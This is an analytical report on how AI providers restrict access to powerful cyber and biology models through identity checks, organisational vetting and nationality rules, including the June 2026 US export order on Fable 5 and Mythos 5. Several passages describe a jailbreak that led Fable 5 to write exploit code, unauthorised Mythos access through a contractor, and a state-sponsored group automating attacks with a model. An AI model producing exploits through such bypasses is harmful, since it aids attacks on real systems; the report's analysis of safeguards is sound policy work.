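Some people fit neither route well. Accounts that a company manages cannot use Advanced Account Security. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a member since April reported that his work address was ineligible for the setting and that support staff suggested a personal one. He opened a personal account, completed Persona's form and received a message that his identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. If his unconfirmed report is accurate, the security rule led him to give up a work address that was useful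 evidence of his role.

### The verification fault of August 2026

In August, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some people who had already passed its check. Members began to report the loss around 19 August in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another thread on the forum. According to a notice posted there, the cause was a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users". OpenAI wrote on its help page that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised for the error and invited these members to apply again under the current requirements, but did not guarantee approval.

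OpenAI's explanation is consistent with two different faults. The process may have approved accounts that had not properly passed, so that some people had reduced safeguards without a valid check until OpenAI noticed. Or it may have lost valid approvals, which would only have cut off legitimate users. OpenAI did not give the cause or the number of accounts affected.

Several members wrote that their second check also failed. One said that he had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month, lost access through the fault and then received a final rejection, at a time when OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. Nobody has confirmed these reports, and people whose second check succeeded had less reason to post. Still, the reports show how little an applicant can infer from a rejection. In the thread on failed verification, another user pointed out that Persona and OpenAI each keep a record of the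 outcome, and asked support whether anyone had compared the two. If the result changed between the two companies, the applicant would see the same message as someone with a forged passport.

### What the checks achieve

An identity check makes an account traceable. NIST gives the example of an operator who changes how much water a dam releases, an action somebody should be accountable for. For AI access, the equivalent might be a request for a working exploit. Traceability also deters users who expect consequences.

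Identity checks make bans easier to enforce, because a banned user can otherwise return with a new email address. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API, and each government ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. A person with one ID could therefore verify only four or five organisations a year, however many email addresses they had. If OpenAI also keeps a record of the IDs behind banned accounts, it can refuse a banned user's next attempt outright, but then it or its contractor must retain information about people who are no longer customers.

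The security key protects an approved account from theft, and thieves target AI accounts. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts. A physical key makes stolen passwords useless. It also checks that the website asking for a login is real, so a fake page cannot capture anything that works elsewhere. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that this makes compromised accounts much more expensive to create and resell. The mechanism is sound, though the alliance has an interest in the claim because it promotes passkeys and OpenAI is a member.

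A physical key protects the login but not everything after it. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew in 2025 that criminals can take over a machine while its owner is logging in. OpenAI's shorter sessions reduce this risk but do not remove it. OpenAI also announced that from 20 November 2026 individuals would lose API access to Daybreak Blue and would have to use it while signed in to ChatGPT. Anyone who holds an API key can use it, so the change closes a gap that the physical key left open.

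### What the checks leave open

Biometric Update writes that the check helps OpenAI determine whether an account belongs to "a real user engaged in legitimate cybersecurity work." Checking a document and a face can establish whether the user is real, but someone with a genuine passport may still intend harm.

The person using an account may also not be the person who passed the check. OpenAI forbids members to share or sell their access, and a security key makes that access harder to steal, but a member can still hand the key to someone else. The login then looks normal, because the key proves only that the person logging in has it.

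Forged and synthetic identities can still pass a check, too. NIST intends IAL2 to limit only basic forgery, and leaves more advanced forgery to the in-person checks of IAL3. According to IT Brew, the FBI warned in December 2024 that fraudsters were increasingly using AI-generated images, video and audio. Better detection helps, but a provider that verifies applicants online has to judge images from a device it doesn't control.

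When an organisation holds the account, the check may identify very few of the people who use it. Litan observed that OpenAI's 2025 scheme verified the organisation and not its users. If one manager's ID verifies a company where 200 employees use the models, the provider has identified one of them. In Daybreak, administrators decide which employees receive access, so OpenAI depends on their records to know who sent a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, which narrows down where a request came from but doesn't identify the employee.

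Banks have dealt with the same problems for much longer. US rules require a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows a new customer's true identity, then to understand how the customer uses the account and report suspicious transactions. Identification alone would miss a money launderer who opens an account in his own name or pays other people to open accounts for him. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024, the Justice Department said one laundering network had moved more than $470 million through the bank by depositing large amounts of cash into nominee accounts, which are held in other people's names. Between 2018 and 2024, the bank also did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume.

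The TD Bank case shows that identified account holders can conceal the person who controls the money. It does not show how much laundering identification prevents, because criminals turned away by a bank do not appear in such cases. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, and probably too favourable to AI providers. A bank carries out the suspicious transfer itself and can see where the money goes, whereas an AI provider sees a request for an exploit but cannot observe the network where any break-in happens.

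### Privacy and data breaches

To get these benefits, users have to give up information they can't easily change. Persona collects government IDs and selfies, mainly as a data processor, handling them on behalf of the company requesting the check. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. Anthropic can still open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes terms under which Persona destroys its scans of facial geometry once the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with it, unless the law requires longer storage.

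Hiring a specialist adds another company from which the data can leak. Axios reports that a breach linked to Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, exposed the names, email addresses and device details of OpenAI customers in 2025. After a breach, people can change their email address but not their face. The risk is unusually serious for security researchers, because an attacker could use a list of verified members to work out whose computers are likely to contain details of unpatched flaws.

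In late October 2026, OpenAI told individual members that it would train on Daybreak Blue sessions in personal accounts from 29 November, partly to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). It planned to do this even though individuals had to enable Advanced Account Security to get Daybreak, and that setting excludes a user's conversations from model training. Daybreak Blue sessions can contain a client's code or unpatched flaws. After protests, OpenAI promised a way to opt out, and in early November it told customers that they could keep opting out, according to The Vanguard USA. The plan did not affect business customers, so only individuals, from whom OpenAI also demanded passports and physical keys, had to defend the confidentiality of their work.

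### Who cannot pass

A strict check excludes people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to apply to a cybersecurity programme such as Daybreak, but the figure would matter if providers extended identity checks to ordinary use of AI. Others have documents that a provider won't accept. Anthropic rejects digital driving licences, scans, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so somebody waiting for a replacement licence may have to wait for AI access as well. Applicants get several attempts and can then ask for help. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions to the company's general ID check. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

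People who work under a pseudonym face a different choice. The volunteer who maintains a file-compression program without giving her name could pass the check if she has a passport, but she would have to reveal her identity to at least one company. That could be dangerous for somebody who publishes flaws in a hostile government's software.

Account security also excludes people. OpenAI's pair of security keys costs $68, discounted from $126, on top of the paid plan. A member who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it. Staff who could restore accounts would be an easy target for thieves.

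To exclude fewer people, Temoshok and colleagues recommend that providers accept different combinations of documents and offer more than one method of comparison. An applicant whose documents don't match, perhaps after a change of name, could see a trusted referee, a specially trained person who may make a judgement based on risk. Someone who is homeless could bring a reference who vouches for their identity. An AI provider could offer the same help to a security researcher without standard documents, though the check would take longer and the provider would have to trust the person who vouched.

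## Judging users by their organisation

Most access programmes consider an applicant's organisation, because an employer or a university can vouch for hundreds of applicants, while a referee vouches for one. An applicant's employer is also better evidence of likely conduct than a passport, because organisations choose whom they hire, train them, supervise their work and can dismiss them for misconduct. Organisations could also lose contracts and damage their reputation if a member misuses a model.

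Reviewing organisations instead of individuals also saves work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes one application per organisation, and administrators can add people later without applying again. If each review took two hours, reviewing 200 companies with 50 security staff each would take 400 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 people individually would take 20,000 hours.

Biologists are used to such checks. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address, as Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. But a first-year student and the head of a laboratory may have the same kind of address, and the address doesn't show that anyone at the university has looked at what its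 holder wants to do.

### Vouching by research institutions

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, want institutions to do more than lend their name. Their proposal covers AI tools that design proteins and genomes. Software cannot reliably predict whether a new protein would be dangerous, and comparing it with known pathogens misses designs that resemble none of them. They would therefore have providers ask whether they trust the user, as banks do under know-your-customer rules. Access would work as follows:

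1. A researcher applies to her own institution instead of the provider.
2. The institution confirms her identity and role, checks that she is not on a government exclusion list, and vouches that her proposed use is legitimate.
3. The provider accepts the word of institutions on its trusted list. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research or a good compliance record, and ask for more when the tool is riskier.
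4. The provider screens what the tool produces and watches for activity that does not fit the declared project. A person reviews the evidence before anyone loses access.
5. A researcher who misuses the tool loses access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for such people can lose access for all its members, and providers share lists of those they have removed.

If a researcher developing an influenza vaccine generates something like a viral protein, a reviewer would see that it fits her project and let her continue. The reviewer would look more closely if the same output came from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes.

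The proposal assumes that institutions already do most of the necessary vetting through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. But biosafety and ethics reviews were designed for other risks. Ethics boards mainly protect research participants, and biosafety committees mainly consider how laboratories handle hazardous material. A project done entirely on a computer may not come before either.

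Feldman and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, as a precedent. Institutions register with the programme, name a responsible official and control who may use the material, but the federal government also assesses the security risk of the individuals. A laboratory can lock pathogens in a freezer, whereas a researcher can query a hosted model from home without anyone at the university seeing the request. Feldman and colleagues accept that institutions see little of how their members use a model, so they leave monitoring to the provider. Institutional vetting therefore covers the researcher and her declared project, but not what she later asks the model.

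The threat of losing access for everybody gives a university a reason to vet people carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet if it discovers misuse. A provider might also hesitate to carry out the threat, since it could mean cutting off 2,000 researchers because two of them misused their access. Shared exclusion lists would stop those two from moving to another provider, but would not make the penalty fairer to the other 1,998.

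Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that a genuine member of a reputable institution could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. Their paper proposes a design but does not test it, so it provides no evidence of how many malicious applicants institutions would catch.

### When the institution has not decided

In many existing programmes, researchers apply directly to the provider. The provider learns where they work, but nobody at the institution has necessarily vouched for them. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) studied what happens next in programmes that offer academics AI models or computing power. Lavinda calls the difference between a researcher receiving access and the institution permitting the intended use the "authorisation gap".

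Lavinda started with 15 access pathways and included ten. Their public terms, as of 19 September 2026, had to offer advanced AI or computing for it, name academic or nonprofit researchers as eligible or as the intended users, and describe a current or future application round. Two cloud-credit schemes dropped out because their pages did not explicitly mention AI, and three other programmes because their deadlines had passed. AI developers ran six of the remaining ten. Two separate coding passes, both assisted by an AI model, produced these counts:

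| What the public terms showed | Programmes, pass 1 | Programmes, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated who was eligible | 9 | 9 |
| Accepted only certain types of institution | 5 | 5 |
| Did not state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reported no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Did not state who is liable for use | 5 | 7 |
| Did not establish a clear path from award to intended use without further institutional action | 8 | 9 |

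Each pass found only three hidden institutional requirements across all ten programmes, although Lavinda had expected many. The terms were usually clear about who could apply but vague about what happened afterwards.

The last row combines confirmed problems with possible and unclear ones, so it looks more alarming than it is. One pass found a single confirmed case in which the researcher needed further action from the institution, and the other found none. The two passes agreed on this question for only five of the ten programmes. They could also share mistakes, since both relied on AI assistance. The sample is small and mostly American, and providers' practices may differ from their public terms.

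Lavinda also followed one case at a US university, whose policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda, who had received a workspace for 25 people, asked whether supervised students could use it with public or unrestricted research information. The IT system opened a ticket automatically, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive answer. The date of the request comes from Lavinda, who was both the researcher and the applicant. The case doesn't show why the delay happened or how common such delays are.

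The workspace apparently came from Anthropic's Team plan for scientists, which was also the one confirmed case in the coding. Anthropic opens this plan to principal investigators (the scientists who lead research projects) and their equivalents at accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes. Lavinda's position was therefore enough for Anthropic, although the university had not yet decided whether the group could use the workspace. Such an affiliation does not show that the employer has approved the use.

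The delay is also relevant to *Know Your Scientist*, in which Feldman and colleagues expect a one-time request to add little to the approvals researchers already need. A university that takes more than 18 days to answer a question about public data is unlikely to be ready to vet projects in pathogen design.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview by organisation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. On 7 April it named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other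 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic justified the choice by saying that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers around the world can target. Repairing one of these systems protects everyone who depends on it.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations to the original group of roughly 50. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations are based in more than 15 countries, and many are from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet its security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial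 Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

The more people an attack on an organisation would affect, the stronger the public-interest case for giving it access to the model so it can find its security flaws before attackers do. But the number of people affected is weak evidence of what any particular employee will do with the model.

The group was also small compared with the need Anthropic described. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members were one in a thousand of those who need them.

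In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that customers on its Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5, the successor model, to scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Other security companies would build the model into their own tools. Users of these products receive a suggested patch or an alert, but they cannot prompt the model directly to ask for an exploit. Because the products limit what anyone can do with the model, the user's employer matters less, and Anthropic can reach more defenders without choosing them so carefully.

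When Anthropic reorganised its programmes in October, it moved Glasswing's members to Specialized Access, its highest tier. Anthropic says they did not need new approval for current models. New applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and describe the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic says that operating critical infrastructure is not enough by itself to qualify. Organisations that joined Glasswing because so many people depend on their software therefore have access that a new applicant could not get for that reason alone.

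The October changes also opened the Mythos models to people outside large organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as available to vetted defenders and life scientists. The lowest cyber tier includes this version and accepts individuals, so an independent researcher can now apply to use a successor to the model that about 50 organisations had in April. This tier has more safeguards than the higher ones.

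### OpenAI's opening to governments

In April 2026 OpenAI opened its cyber programme to federal, state and local government bodies. Gold, in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reported for CNN that bodies that OpenAI had verified and approved could get versions of its models with fewer guardrails. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, told Gold that OpenAI should not be the only one to decide who gets access and which needs come first. She wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence and "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50".

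This gave smaller public bodies a route that Glasswing's first round did not. A town that runs its own water system also needs to find the system's flaws, even if an attack would affect only 20,000 people. StateScoop reports that a separate Anthropic programme offers state and local governments credits, training and technical support, but that it covers publicly available models such as Claude Opus 4.8, not Mythos.

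OpenAI's approach was broader than Anthropic's, but it still started from the type of organisation applying. A county government's IT department might use a model to repair the payroll system, while the county's police might use the same model to break into a suspect's phone. Breaking into the phone may be lawful with a warrant, but it is not the cyber defence that OpenAI opened the programme for. To tell these uses apart, OpenAI would have to look at the department and the task as well as the county.

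### Members nobody has examined

A provider that approves an organisation can end up giving access to people it has never considered. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user. If a software firm has 60 people on such a plan and only four do security work, the other 56 also get the reduced safeguards. Anthropic advises customers not to give access to employees who don't need it. Firms on its Enterprise plan can follow this advice by assigning access by role, but firms on a Team plan can't. For Red Team Access, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application, and it must attest that it carries out background checks.

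A provider can approve an entire organisation with one review, but the risk of misuse grows with the number of people given access. If one employee in 5,000 would misuse a powerful model, a team of 50 has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a company that gives access to 20,000 employees can expect to include four. Limiting the number of users, as Red Team Access does, reduces this risk more directly than further study of the company's reputation.

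Contractors make it harder to say who belongs to an organisation. In April, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that a group had been using Mythos without permission since its release. One member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and the group combined this person's access with leaked information about the company's practices to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. On this account, the weakness was in Anthropic's own supply chain, so the incident is not evidence that it chose the wrong partners for Glasswing, although those partners' contractors could create a similar weakness.

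### People without a recognised institution

Judging people by their organisation also excludes some whose work would be legitimate and useful. For example, Anthropic's Red Team Access is open to testing firms but not to testers who work alone. A firm can offer as proof a recent CVE credit, a public record that names it as the finder of a vulnerability. A lone tester might therefore qualify by registering a company and reporting the next vulnerability she finds in its name, although her skill and intentions would be the same.

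She would also have to meet the tier's security requirements, which include devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. These are sensible protections against theft, but a provider could ask an individual to meet them too. A small firm without a CVE credit or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work. A new firm without such proof would therefore have to wait, even if its testers were very good.

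Small open-source projects had a different problem in Glasswing's first months. Partners could use Mythos to scan open-source code, so a volunteer maintainer might receive reports of flaws it had found without having access to it to help fix them. By June, Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. The company had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited maintainers to apply for access through a separate programme. In August it added a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help maintainers.

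In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI also considers the institutions' governance and safety. A service agreement gives OpenAI a contract it can enforce, but a poorly funded institute with excellent biosafety may not be able to afford one.

Carter and Butchello write that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer, poorer or nontraditional ones, particularly in the Global South. This is their own judgement, but several interviewees asked for flexible criteria that would recognise legitimate users in such places. One wanted a person rather than automated checks to assess the information, and another stressed free or cheap access. Carter and Butchello conducted six interviews about existing or planned access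 schemes and 15 about their own framework, then discussed a draft at a workshop. Expert interviews can identify this bias but not how many researchers it shuts out.

The bias can arise even when reviewers are fair, because the usual signs of a trustworthy institution also reflect its age and wealth. Feldman and colleagues suggest factors that include federally funded research and an existing relationship with the provider. A new institute in Nairobi may have neither, even if its staff are as careful as those at an old American university. Without access, it also cannot build the relationship or compliance record that would help it qualify next time.

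Providers can accept other evidence. For less risky tools, Carter and Butchello would let applicants show that they belong to a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation, and reviewers could check an unfamiliar institution's website. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher if it vets her and takes responsibility for overseeing her work. Many institutions would probably decline, because they would be risking their own access for somebody who may bring them no benefit. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a further sign of risk. But a researcher may fail to find a sponsor because she knows nobody at a university, and counting the refusal against her would penalise her a second time for working alone.

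## Judging users by nationality and location

A passport from a friendly country is weaker evidence of how its holder will use an AI model than a job at a reputable firm is, because a country, unlike an employer, does not choose most of its citizens and cannot dismiss them. Governments still use nationality and location as tests because they worry about rival states as well as individual criminals, and because their courts have little power abroad.

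A rule about foreign users could define "foreign" by a person's citizenship, permanent residence, location when using the model, or employer. The employer test is ambiguous because a company can be registered in one country and have its owners in another.

### Four people on one team

Suppose a security firm is registered in Delaware, belongs to a German group and has a team of four who look for flaws in hospital software. Asha is an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the UK, and is working in Boston for a year. Ben is an American who has settled in Munich. Chen is a Chinese citizen who lives in Boston and holds a green card, which gives him permanent residence in the United States. David is a Canadian in Toronto. A provider that wants to limit access to the United States would get these results:

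| Test | Asha | Ben | Chen | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizenship | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| US permanent residence | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Use inside the US | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| US-registered employer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| US-owned employer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| US order of 12 June 2026 | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs no licence | Needs a licence |

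All four do the same work for the same hospitals. The last row applies the wording of an order that the US government sent to Anthropic in June 2026. Ben needs a licence despite his American passport because the order covered every destination outside the United States. Chen, the Chinese citizen, is the only one of the four who does not need a licence.

### Deemed exports

Chen's result follows from how US export law defines a foreigner. Exporting usually means sending something abroad, but it can also happen inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation on deemed exports, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a colleague shows Asha a controlled design in Boston, he has exported it to the UK.

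The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls within the Commerce Department, includes almost the same case in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013. Under the FAQs, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the UK counts as a UK recipient whether she is at home, visiting Germany or in the United States. Her employer normally needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the UK. The ordinary rule therefore treats countries differently, and sharing technology with a Russian visitor might require a licence when sharing it with Asha would not.

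The rule does not apply to US citizens, green card holders, or refugees and people with asylum who meet the legal conditions for protection. Employers can get this wrong. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the US Justice Department alleged in a complaint that SpaceX had refused to hire or consider refugees and people with asylum, while claiming that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. An AI provider that screened users by passport could make a similar mistake.

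The United States counts nationality in more than one way. Its separate rules for military technology treat a release to a person as a release to every country where that person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Under those rules, Asha would count as both Indian and British.

BIS sometimes considers a person's ties as well as their formal status. If nationality is unclear, it looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. An Indian scientist on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, a US export blacklist, still works for that organisation, so he needs a licence even for technology that anyone else could take to India without one. Such ties are better evidence than a passport of a connection to a foreign government or weapons programme.

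### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg obtained the letter to Anthropic, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He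 expressly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He made no distinction between countries, so the same requirement applied to British and Russian nationals.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. A French engineer at the company in San Francisco, for example, would have needed a licence to use a model she had helped build.

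Anthropic cut off Americans in the United States the same evening, although the order did not require it to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Providers' existing checks would not have helped much. An ordinary US driving licence does not show citizenship. A passport does, but a provider relying on Chen's would wrongly exclude him unless he also showed his green card. A network address shows only where a request appears to come from.

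Checking nationality is harder when the customer is a business. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a sales tool or coding program may call a restricted model on behalf of staff abroad. To obey a nationality rule, the business would have to know the status of everyone whose requests pass through its software.

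The tests give mixed results for Legion, a company that makes tools for lawyers, much as they do for the invented team. Legion is based in the United States but employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion sued the government and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". This is a litigant's description of its own losses, but the case shows that a rule aimed at foreigners can also interrupt an American company's work.

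On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 in a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. A Canadian could now use Mythos 5 if they worked for a listed company but not if they worked for an unlisted one, so the test had shifted from nationality to employer. Fable 5 remained restricted even though it had more safeguards, and the more dangerous Mythos 5 returned first because it went to users the government could name.

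Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic and Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

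### The reasons for the order

The government put little in writing about why it acted. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters reported the second ground as Lutnick's concern, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), whereas Bloomberg wrote that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if he named a danger without explaining how these models created it.

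Anthropic's explanation is that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could produce the same exploit. If the results are right, the jailbreak gave foreign attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic was defending its own product. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter in which four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to these models.

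Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, declined to confirm this to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

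If a jailbreak was the main concern, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address it. A prompt that gets around Fable 5's safeguards works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Moscow. Excluding foreigners would make the jailbreak harder for foreign intelligence services to use, though they could still go through an American's account. Anthropic says it responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, regardless of the user's nationality. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, which affects users everywhere.

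### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order assumed that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner uses it over the internet. Export law clearly could cover giving someone the weights, but a user of a hosted model never sees the weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

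Commerce could reply that someone can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work.

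Legion raised this question in its lawsuit on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The government has not given up its claim to the power. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models.

### The case for geographic limits

Some attackers work for governments, which give them money and protection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an attack on about 30 targets.

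A government may also restrict foreign access to keep an advantage over rivals. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* asks why a state would share a tool that helps rivals repair flaws its own hackers could exploit. This reasoning would justify refusing a foreign hospital that wants only to protect its patients. Unlike the concern about state-sponsored attackers, it is a reason to restrict legitimate use abroad.

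Sanctions are simpler for a provider, which must obey them whatever the user intends. US sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services.

Courts provide another reason. American prosecutors can have an attacker in Ohio arrested, but not one in a country that refuses to extradite him.

These reasons support different tests. The limited reach of courts is a reason to check where users are, since American prosecutors could more easily have Asha arrested in Boston than Ben in Munich. Worry about hostile states is a reason to check for ties to those states, and sanctions require providers to check particular parties and places. A rule against all foreigners is much broader than any of these tests, but it could make sense for a few days while officials prepare a narrower one, because a hostile state's agents may hold other countries' passports.

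### The case against geographic limits

A geographic limit doesn't stop domestic attackers, and most of the people it excludes are innocent. Suppose a model has four million users at home, of whom one in 100,000 is an attacker, and six million abroad, where the rate is twice as high. That makes 40 attackers at home and 120 abroad. Excluding everyone abroad stops at most 120 attackers and leaves 40 with access, while almost 50,000 legitimate users lose access for every attacker stopped. This could be worthwhile if each attack would be catastrophic, but for lesser harms a provider should look for a more precise test.

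Many of the people excluded also protect software that Americans use. If a volunteer in Brazil maintains a program that runs in US hospitals, refusing her a model that can find flaws leaves American patients less safe. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the June controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, although that number does not measure how much defensive work the shutdown prevented.

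Foreign users also come to depend on one government's permission. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that in June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved. RUSI warns that allies can lose access to a model overnight, and that restrictions may push countries towards building their own or relying on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. If countries do this, US providers would no longer be able to monitor those users for misuse. Whether they do will depend partly on how well the open models perform.

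Providers can set geographic limits without an order like the one in June. OpenAI's Daybreak Access is unavailable in some regions, so a defender in one of them cannot join, however good her record is. If OpenAI applies the limit by location, she could qualify by moving to a region where it is available.

### How allied countries sought access

When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get access, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. The European Commission negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

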